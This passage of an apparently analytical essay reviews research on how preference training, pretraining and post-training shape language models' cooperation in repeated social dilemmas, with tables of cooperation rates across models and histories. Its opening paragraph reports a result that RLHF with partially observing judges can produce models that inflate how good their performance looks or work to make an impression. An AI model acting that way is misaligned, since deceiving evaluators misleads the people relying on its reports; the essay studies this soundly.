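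Another difficulty is that judges may see only one side of a deal. If the purchasing agent reports that it has secured a fair price, and the judge cannot see the supplier's costs or messages, the judge is rating the report as much as the deal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses feedback from people who observe only part of what happens. It proves that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce a model that makes its performance look better than it is, works to make an impression, or both. In some cases, accounting for the judges' limited view makes it possible to determine the reward from their feedback, apart from a constant. In other realistic cases, the reward remains ambiguous.

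A clear majority can also be ambiguous. If 88% of judges prefer the cooperative reply, they may value what it does for the partner, or they may habitually pick the politer wording without giving the deal much thought. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, any candidate reward can fit the observed choices exactly when combined with suitable default leanings of this kind. A larger reward model or more ratings of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity.

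### Whole conversations, pretraining and general traits

RLHF began with judges comparing single answers, but researchers have since extended it to entire conversations, as the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), models trained on judgements of whole educational dialogues did significantly better than models trained on judgements of single turns. The researchers suspect that this is partly because it is hard to judge in advance how one decision will affect the rest of a conversation. The judge was Google's Gemini Ultra, not a person, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how well people would do the judging.

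Longer transcripts weaken the argument only if some of them include a partner that defects. Ten rounds of always cooperating look exactly like ten rounds of tit-for-tat when the partner never defects, so the judge has no basis for preferring one over the other.

Even when the transcript shows cheating, judges may disagree about the right response. Suppose half of them want the agent to retaliate and half want it to forgive. Their pooled choices would split 50 to 50, as they would if the judges had no opinion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot recover the mix of opinions behind them, and that judges would have to rank three or more. For cooperation, the natural third option is a response in between, such as one proportionate penalty followed by an offer to resume cooperating. Rankings that include this option could show that most judges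 reject both permanent retaliation and unconditional forgiveness.

A deeper objection is that nobody needs to teach a language model reciprocity, because human writing is full of it. Contracts, novels and internet arguments all show people withdrawing help from those who cheat them. A model trained on this text would learn how to respond to a defection even if no rater had ever seen one.

The mathematics of RLHF partly supports this. When two answers have equal reward, the exact solution of the training objective leaves their relative odds as they were in the starting model. Pretraining therefore still influences the choice between answers that the ratings don't distinguish. It also influences the reward, since developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied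 ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. More generally, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

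That experiment is about single words, so it is weak evidence of how either family would treat a cheating supplier. But it does show that training on identical ratings can leave different values in place. On this reply, then, something other than the ratings determines the strategy. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the base model learned and whether later training preserves it.

Preference training may instil general traits. A model that learns from thousands of ordinary conversations to be considerate might also be considerate in a negotiation, because neural networks often generalise beyond their training examples. This seems plausible, but a trait can carry over to new situations without the judgement about when to use it.

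*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with people from an earlier experiment. The models played 100 rounds of the game, with the moves disguised as colours. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when their partners kept changing, which makes sense because a stranger cannot return a favour later. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and two models cooperated more with changing partners. Some of this may not be cooperation, because the cooperative move was always "blue", which the prompt listed first, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%.

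### Cooperation in the base model

If the ratings leave so much undetermined, the cooperative tendency may come from pretraining. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) looks for this tendency inside Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compares the instruction-tuned version with its base model.

Four instruction-tuned models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt included an instruction to maximise their own payoff and a statement that mutual defection was the equilibrium, the outcome from which neither player gains by changing its move alone. When limited to one-word answers, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen models still cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

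To see how the small model reached its choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens. A language model processes a prompt in layers (32 in this model), each of which updates an internal representation of the text. Normally the model converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that conversion after every layer, which gives a rough picture of how the prediction develops. The researchers compared the probabilities of only two words, "Cooperate" and "Defect".

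The readings were averaged over 50 prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds, in which both players had always defected. In the instruction-tuned model, defection was favoured through roughly the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose sharply to 95% near the end, before falling to 39% at the last layer. In the base model, it passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% and stayed high. Instruction tuning had therefore restrained a cooperative tendency already present in the base model.

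The result is striking, but it comes from one pair of models, and the base-model readings come from an earlier version of the procedure with less controlled prompts. Instruction tuning also combines several kinds of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference feedback. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) separated the stages in seven model families and found that most of the average extra fall in cooperation with longer histories was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest, but did not test, that the base model absorbed its tendency from the cooperative tone of human writing.

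"Cooperative" is also a doubtful description of what they found. When they replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", keeping the payoffs the same, the late surge in the small model disappeared. The three larger models, which had cooperated in every round, now cooperated in 36% to 52% of rounds. On six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Much of the tendency seems to be a response to the word "cooperate", which will rarely appear in the options a purchasing agent faces.

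The researchers also controlled the choice directly by fixing one component of the small model's internal representation at layer 22. This raised the probability of cooperating from 0% to over 92%, and the model's text remained fluent. This is much stronger evidence than the readings alone, because it shows that the component affects the decision. But when they repeated the search for the component on new prompts, they found a different one, and fixing it had almost no effect. Their description of a single "circuit" may therefore be too simple.

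A more basic problem with their account of the larger models is that Llama-3-70B's lens reading contradicts its behaviour. They report that the final readings match how cooperative each model was when it reasoned step by step, and they put Llama-3-70B at the cooperative end of the scale. The lens gave it an 82% probability of cooperating, but its score when reasoning step by step was 0.00, which they define as mutual defection.

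The same experiments illustrate the argument about undetermined strategies. The three larger models cooperated in self-play, but all three soon defected when paired with Llama-3-8B, which was defecting. Their games with one another contained no evidence that their cooperation was conditional, so a judge who rated only those games could not have encouraged or discouraged this response to defection.

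### What post-training does to human-like choices

Two larger studies compare base models with post-trained ones, which have been fine-tuned and usually preference-optimised as well. Both measure how well the models predict what people do, rather than how cooperatively the models play. The results bear on whether knowledge of human reciprocity survives training.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model the record of a game up to a decision and recorded the probability it assigned to each available choice. The base model predicted people's decisions better than the aligned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. This advantage persisted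 when both models received the same plain-text prompts, so prompt format does not explain it.

In games with only one round, the result reversed, and the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs. The same pattern appeared within longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They did worse once people had a history with a partner to respond to, rather than at prediction in general.

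Shapira and colleagues explain this by arguing that human judges reward fair and cooperative answers, so training suppresses the bluffing and retaliation that people actually practise. This fits the argument about preference feedback, but they did not examine any judges' ratings. Their results from one-round games also complicate the explanation. Post-trained models' predictions in these games were usually closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium than the base models' were, and in a prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is to defect. If post-training taught models to expect approved behaviour, we would expect their predictions in that game to shift towards cooperation.

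Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar loss across a much wider range of behaviour. Their collection of psychological experiments, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from more than 208,000 participants. Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted these responses less well than their base models in almost every direct comparison. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

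These effects are small and were largest in tests of language and reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about cooperation. The loss also does not seem inevitable. Centaur, a model the researchers had fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's behaviour better even on tasks outside its training data. The effect of post-training on knowledge of human behaviour depends on what the developers train for.

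A model can also retaliate even if it predicts retaliation poorly. Researchers have to watch trained models play with partners that cheat to find out how the models treat them.

### Differences between providers and model generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other dilemmas about shared costs or resources. The options had randomly assigned, neutral letters as names, so an attraction to the word "cooperate" cannot explain the results. In most games, the models were told there would be ten rounds.

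The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the cooperation games their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares this with about 37% for people, but that figure comes from prisoner's dilemmas played once. People tend to cooperate more when they will meet again, as they did in the data that Gao and Raffo used, so a fair comparison would probably use a higher human rate.

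The models also faced different partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy. A conditional cooperator's score depends on how its partners play. In the rounds used to measure reciprocity, Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated on the previous move 72% of the time, compared with only 31% for GPT-5 Nano.

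Affonso's figures allow a rough correction for differences in the models' partners. GPT-5 Nano cooperated after 2.1% of its partners' cooperative moves and 1.0% of their defections, so with Opus's mix of partners it would still have cooperated in only about 2% of rounds. The gap between those two models is therefore real, but it is less certain how much Anthropic's own models differ. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, some 30 points less than Anthropic's larger models, and Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. But half of the moves Haiku responded to were defections. With Opus's mix, its rate would be about 51%, against 68% for Opus by the same calculation. The correction ignores first rounds and doesn't account for cooperative players drawing more cooperation from their partners, but it suggests that a good part of the difference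 came from the choice of partners.

Comparisons between generations are cleaner, as long as they stay within one line of models:

| Model line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
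| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative. Cooperation in both companies' larger models rose or fell without a clear trend. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller class. Between Mini models, cooperation fell eightfold, which is still a large change for a firm that upgrades its purchasing agent and expects the new version to treat suppliers as the old one did.

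Many of the models distinguished between partners that cooperated and partners that defected. Opus 4.6 cooperated after 92.8% of cooperative moves and 4.5% of defections, which is close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash was less forgiving, cooperating after 83.6% of cooperative moves and 0.3% of defections. GPT-4o Mini cooperated after 18.3% of defections. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after a cooperative move (14.3%), so a partner could profit from defecting against it. The models therefore differed in how they responded to a partner's moves, which friendly examples leave unspecified.

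Affonso's results also offer limited support for the idea that general traits carry over. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates of cooperation and trust, at least in Anthropic's case. But the more cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining games, so a developer who measured a model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would learn little about how much it demands when bargaining.

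Only the final round shows whether a model cooperates when no rounds remain. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 (56.3%), Opus 4.6 (56.9%) and Sonnet 4.6 (58.9%) still cooperated in most final rounds, but Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32.2%. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

Affonso suggests that the three Claude models value cooperation in itself, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even at the end. A simpler explanation is that they reciprocate and ignore the fact that the game is ending. A tit-for-tat player also cooperates in the last round if its partner has just cooperated, and Opus 4.6's cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds nine and ten. Affonso accepts that the experiment cannot rule this out. A better test would first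 establish that the model knows defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff, and then see whether it defects.

The cause of the differences between companies is even more speculative. Affonso guesses that Anthropic's constitutional training, in which a model judges answers against written principles, instils more consistent habits than other companies' RLHF. The steady rates of the larger Claude models fit this guess, but they also fit many other explanations, since the companies differ in their pretraining data, model sizes and the rest of their training. OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so one company's general approach to feedback can evidently produce very different results. Affonso says the mechanism cannot be identified from these data. Identifying it would require training the same base model with and without the constitutional stage, then having both versions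 play the same partners.

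## Whether cooperation survives longer histories, new payoffs and new framings

A cooperation rate measures how a model behaves in one setting. Affonso reported a rate of 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly from ten-round games, which is weak evidence of what the model would do over hundreds of rounds, for larger sums, or in Vietnamese. These are all distribution shifts, but a robust agent shouldn't respond to every shift in the same way. It should behave as before if every price is converted from dollars to cents, because the dilemma hasn't changed, but it has a reason to change its behaviour if a supplier starts to cheat.

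| What changes | Example for the purchasing agent | Should its behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of visible history | It sees 40 past orders instead of 2 | Only if the extra orders reveal something about the supplier |
| Size of all payoffs | Prices in cents instead of dollars | No |
| Balance of payoffs | Cheating becomes more profitable compared with honest trade | Possibly |
| Wording | A "business meeting" becomes a "chat between friends" | Not if the facts are the same |
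| Language | The supplier writes in Vietnamese | No |
| Partners | The supplier starts delivering late | Yes |

Partners are a special source of shift because they respond to the agent. In a repeated game, each move influences the partner's next move and both become part of the next prompt, whereas the prompts in an ordinary test are fixed in advance. Suppose a developer retrains the purchasing agent to retaliate a little sooner. Suppliers' agents retaliate in turn, and the purchasing agent's prompts soon contain histories full of defections that were rare in the training data. Other companies also update their agents, so the shift continues after training ends.

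### Longer histories

Reciprocity requires memory, so agents that remember more might cooperate better. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds in their prompt. The prompt also included a 99% chance of another round and instructions to maximise their long-run total and reason in writing before each choice.

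The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player with the lower claim also takes 2 points from the other. Two players who claim 5 earn 5 points each, but a player who claims 4 against a claim of 5 earns 6. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. In the trust game, players earn 10 points each if both trust each other and 4 each if neither does.

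The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves with 2 visible rounds and then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
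| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cases of a "memory curse", in which cooperation falls as the visible history grows. In 15 of them it fell by more than 20 percentage points. The three smaller falls were all in Mistral-7B, and one of them, from 38% to 35%, hardly counts as a memory curse. The other ten combinations stayed close to full cooperation, although Qwen's rate in the trust game dipped to 90% with ten visible rounds.

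The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known of these games, was the least revealing. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round, with anywhere from 1 to 80 rounds visible. One of the five was GPT-OSS-120B, whose cooperation in the trust game fell from 93% to 7%, so a developer who tested only the prisoner's dilemma would have missed this drop.

When cooperation fell, rewards usually fell too. Gemma's average reward in the trust game dropped from 8.59 points a round to 5.19. However, the cooperation rate does not fully predict rewards in that game. In a version without written reasoning, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in only 54% of moves with one visible round but still averaged 10 points, the same as it would earn under full cooperation.

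Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how long a defection stays in the partner's prompt. If an agent defects by accident in round 10, a partner that sees two rounds no longer sees the defection by round 13, while one that sees 80 rounds still sees it in round 90. If the partner retaliates, the retaliation is recorded too, and the prompt gradually fills with reasons to defect. A short memory therefore works rather like the forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. People may need some forgetting as well. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and others in which long memories reduced human cooperation.

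Word counts from the models' written reasoning fit this account, but only loosely. Defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent with 80 visible rounds as with two, while cooperative words became less frequent, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Combinations that kept cooperating also used more words about the future. But the researchers' list of backward-looking words includes "pattern" and "consistently", which can describe a long record of cooperation as well as one of betrayal. The words may also reflect a decision the model reached for other reasons.

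### Invented histories and choices without reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested whether long prompts reduce cooperation merely by being long. They kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced all but the most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. With only two real rounds left, cooperation rose from 7% to 97% in Llama-3.3-70B, from 2% to 88% in Llama-4-Scout and from 10% to 84% in Gemma. GPT-OSS-20B recovered only to 36%, and Mistral went from 35% to 45%. With 40 real rounds, cooperation in Gemma and Llama-4-Scout was back below 12%.

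This is good evidence that the content of the history matters more than its length. But the invented rounds also gave each agent a partner with a long record of cooperating, which is a good reason to cooperate, just as watching a partner defect dozens of times is a good reason to stop. Much of the memory curse may therefore be ordinary conditional cooperation between two copies that cannot return to cooperating after a run of defections. If so, the weakness is in recovery, and a purchasing agent that remembered a supplier's real frauds would not be an example of it.

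Forgetting also leaves an agent open to exploitation. When a GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw only the last two rounds played the public goods game with two that had long memories, it contributed in 38% of rounds and subsidised the others, which contributed in 5%. But agents with long memories did not always make a group less cooperative. Groups of three Llama-4-Scout agents cooperated 90% of the time when two had long memories and one had a short memory, compared with 83% when all three had short memories.

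In another test, the agents answered without writing any reasoning first, which changed some results greatly. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it answered directly, but in only 7% of moves when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the curse, because listing past defections makes another one easier to justify. Consistent with this, other researchers have found that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games.

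The highlighted examples, however, come from the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation the most. Across all 28 combinations with 80 visible rounds, leaving out the reasoning raised cooperation in 17, made no difference in seven and lowered it in four. In the public goods game, Gemma's cooperation fell from 53% with reasoning to 0% without it. Without reasoning, its cooperation was 0% at every history length except three rounds, where it was 79%. That looks more like an erratic habit of picking one option than an intuition for or against cooperating. Switching off the reasoning therefore does not reliably increase cooperation.

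### A LoRA adapter as a probe

If cooperation collapses because agents stop thinking about the future, training them to think about it should help. Liu and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, the only model besides GPT-OSS-20B whose cooperation fell in all four games. They collected written reasoning from six models playing the public goods game, discarded passages without words about the future, and had Llama-3.3-70B score 12,000 of the rest for forward-looking content, logic and attention to the actual history. Further filtering and removing near-duplicates left 1,751 passages. They trained Mistral-7B on these using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

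The adapter had a large effect. The table shows cooperation rates with 80 visible rounds.

| Game | Original Mistral-7B | With adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 |

The model had not trained on three of these games. The traveler's dilemma is the most convincing case of transfer because the label A0, which marked a contribution in the training passages, marks the lowest and most selfish claim in that game. A model that had only learned to answer "A0" would have done worse than before. The improvement was less steady than it appears in the table. At some shorter history lengths, between 12% and 25% of runs in the traveler's dilemma still collapsed into undercutting. Performance on general tests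 hardly changed. Mathematics scores rose by 2.4 points, and three other scores fell by less than one.

Liu and colleagues call the adapter a probe rather than a solution. They built it to test whether a style of reasoning affects cooperation, whereas other projects train on cooperative reasoning to get a better agent. They acknowledge a weakness in this test. Although they selected passages by style and never by the final choice, 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned to look ahead, to cooperate, or both. A clean test would need a second adapter trained on passages that also end in cooperation but reach it differently, such as by appealing to fairness.

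A more serious problem with the adapter as a solution is that all the reported tests are self-play. Without games against a partner that defects, we can't tell whether the model now cooperates conditionally or lets any partner exploit it. Ten rounds against a partner that always defects would settle this.

### The same models before and after post-training

The adapter shows that fine-tuning can weaken the memory curse. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the usual fine-tuning strengthens the curse. They compared the base, SFT and preference-optimised versions of seven small open models, 21 checkpoints in all. Copies of each checkpoint played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, under 84 different sets of payoffs, seeing either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. The main results are averages over the six games that have two actions. The next table shows the change in cooperation,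 in percentage points, when the agents saw 40 rounds instead of 2.

| Model line | Base | SFT | Preference-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
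| **Average** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

On average, supervised fine-tuning adds 6.9 points to the decline, most of the total increase, and preference or reward optimisation adds another 2.8. Neither figure is precise, because the comparison covers only seven model lines. I recomputed the 95% intervals from the reported averages and spreads, with negative values meaning a larger decline. The interval for the first step is −13.7 to −0.2 points, which only just excludes zero, and the interval for the second is −6.9 to +1.2, which includes it. The comparison is therefore not firm evidence that preference optimisation makes the memory curse worse. Changing only the preference data might leave most of the decline in place.

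The word "amplifies", which Liu and colleagues use for this effect, also needs care, because some base models barely respond to anything in these games. SmolLM2's base model cooperated in about 99% of moves at every payoff in five of the six games, yet made nearly the lowest possible claims in the traveler's dilemma. It may simply tend to choose a particular option. A model like that will not cooperate less as the history gets longer, because it hardly uses the history. Post-training may, among other things, teach models to read the history and act on it.

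The results on payoffs support this reading. Liu and colleagues made contributing to a public good less and less worthwhile by cutting what each player receives per contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4. On a fitted line, contributions fell by about 3 points for base models, 10 for SFT models and 10.5 for preference-optimised models. A more capable player would also respond to such a change, so greater sensitivity is not a fault in itself. But two base models, InternLM2 and Nemotron, also showed clear declines, so ignoring the history cannot be the full explanation.

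Post-training also lowered cooperation overall. With 40 visible rounds, models from both post-training stages cooperated less on average than the base models in each of the six games. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay to benefit the others, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, SFT models about 14% and preference-optimised models about 10%. But the training did not simply make models more selfish, because average claims in the traveler's dilemma rose from about 40% of the possible range to 67% for SFT models and 62% for preference-optimised models.

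Later training can raise cooperation without removing its sensitivity to history. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven checkpoints, from its base model to a final stage of software engineering training. The first and last checkpoints cooperated almost equally often with 40 visible rounds (54.5% and 54.3%). But when the visible history grew from 2 to 40 rounds, cooperation fell by 6.4 percentage points in the base model and 10.4 in the final model. Testing only at 40 rounds would have missed this difference.

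### Why one-shot cooperation can vanish

In single decisions without history, the preference-optimised models contributed to the public good 8.6 percentage points more often than the SFT models. With 40 rounds visible in repeated play, they contributed 0.8 points less often. The same reversal occurred in two other games. With a shared resource that players can overuse, the difference went from 3.5 points more cooperation to 7.1 points less. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost, it went from 2.7 points more to 7.3 points less. Results varied widely between model lines, and all seven moved in the same direction only in the volunteer's dilemma. A lower rate is also least clearly a failure in that game, because a second volunteer pays the cost without helping anybody.

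A one-shot decision measures how an agent opens, whereas a long game depends mostly on what it does after something goes wrong. Suppose two copies of an agent each cooperate with probability $p$ after a round in which both cooperated, and with probability $f$ after any other round. In the long run, the share $m$ of rounds in which both cooperate satisfies

$$m = p^2 m + f^2(1-m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{f^2}{f^2 + 1 - p^2}.$$

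Let $p$ be 98%, so that slips are rare. An agent that resumes cooperating with probability $f$ = 60% achieves mutual cooperation in 90% of rounds, while one with $f$ = 20% achieves it in only 50%. If the less forgiving agent opens with cooperation 90% of the time and the more forgiving one 80% of the time, the less forgiving agent looks better in a one-shot test but does much worse over 200 rounds. Preference comparisons of single answers to friendly prompts provide information about the opening but almost none about $f$.

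Self-play cannot fully separate a change in the agent from a change in its partner, because both players are the same checkpoint and each checkpoint produces its own history. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the SFT and preference-optimised models identical records from earlier public goods games and asked for one decision. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, showing the records instead of hiding them lowered contributions by 16 points in the SFT models and by 22 in the preference-optimised ones. Partner behaviour cannot explain the larger drop in the preference-optimised models, since the records were the same. The difference between the two drops is also uncertain, because results vary so much across model lines.

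Showing records also lowered contributions in decisions that the prompt described as final, by 16 points in the SFT models and 12 in the preference-optimised ones, although the payoff from contributing in a last round does not depend on the past. This fits the simpler explanation suggested earlier for Claude's cooperation in final rounds, that the models reciprocate and ignore that the game is ending.

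### The same game in other numbers, languages and words

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number $\lambda$ should make no difference to an agent that cares only about those payoffs. If action $a$ pays more than action $b$, so that $u(a) > u(b)$, then $\lambda u(a) > \lambda u(b)$, and the best replies and equilibria stay the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested LLM agents against this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

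Five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20, played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt described an interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 or 10, which the researchers multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the penalties, but often in opposite directions for different models, so the average did not represent any single model. The effect of scale also depended strongly on the language.

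Each agent also had a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty in the prompt was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when given the selfish persona than when given the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona. An instruction to be cooperative may therefore backfire when the numbers are small, and a firm that tested it only on large contracts would miss this.

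The language results are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues kept the wording of an earlier set of prompts, in which the Chinese and Arabic versions list penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward. The cooperative option carries the higher penalty whatever the partner does (10 rather than 6, or 2 rather than 0), so an agent that mistook the penalties for rewards would choose it every time and appear fully cooperative. Han and colleagues sensibly treat the five versions as different prompts rather than translations of one. This problem does not affect the finding about scale, because they compared scales within each language.

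Changes in wording can have even larger effects. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari that presented identical payoffs either as a business meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials with the business story and in about 99% with the friendly one. Cooperation rose from 3% to 91% for Llama 2 and from 9% to 32% for GPT-3.5. These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the figures were read off published charts.

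The swing from 0% to 99% means that the story almost entirely determined GPT-4's choice, which is a risk in a negotiation because the other side can choose the story. Some sensitivity to the story is still reasonable. Friends usually meet again and care about each other, so an agent should not treat a user's friends exactly like rival executives. People also cooperate more when a dilemma has a communal name than when it has a commercial one.

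Perfect consistency would not prove much either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 scores as the most robust of the three models because it cooperated fairly little under both stories. An agent could score perfectly by ignoring the game, so a test of wording needs a companion test in which the payoffs change and the agent ought to respond.

### Cooperation that does not adapt

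Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran a test of that kind on one production model from each of five companies, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. Contributing is therefore best for the group only when $p$ is above one half.

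Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. At a risk of 10%, each member of a group that does this ends with 20 units, but would average 36 if nobody contributed. A very cautious player might accept that loss as insurance. At zero risk there is nothing to insure against, yet four of the five models still contributed. Neutral wording did not change the pattern. Telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

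Ignorance does not fully explain this, because several models correctly identified in separate questions which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but still contributed the same amount in the game. These models would score close to 1 on the measure of persistence defined earlier. But their cooperation persists partly because they hardly respond to the stakes, which is different from recognising the same dilemma in a new setting.

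The models also adapted poorly to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players that either always contributed nothing or always contributed the maximum. The group cannot reach the target in the first case and reaches it without help in the second, so anything the model contributes is wasted in both cases. No model responded by contributing nothing, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

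When different models played together, habits that had worked in self-play could fail. For example, if five agents each contribute exactly 20 and the sixth skips the last round, the pool reaches 118 instead of 120. At a risk of 90%, the expected payoff for each of the five falls from 20 units to 2, while the sixth can expect 2.2. Within any one group, whoever contributes less earns more, unless the catastrophe is certain and leaves everyone with nothing.

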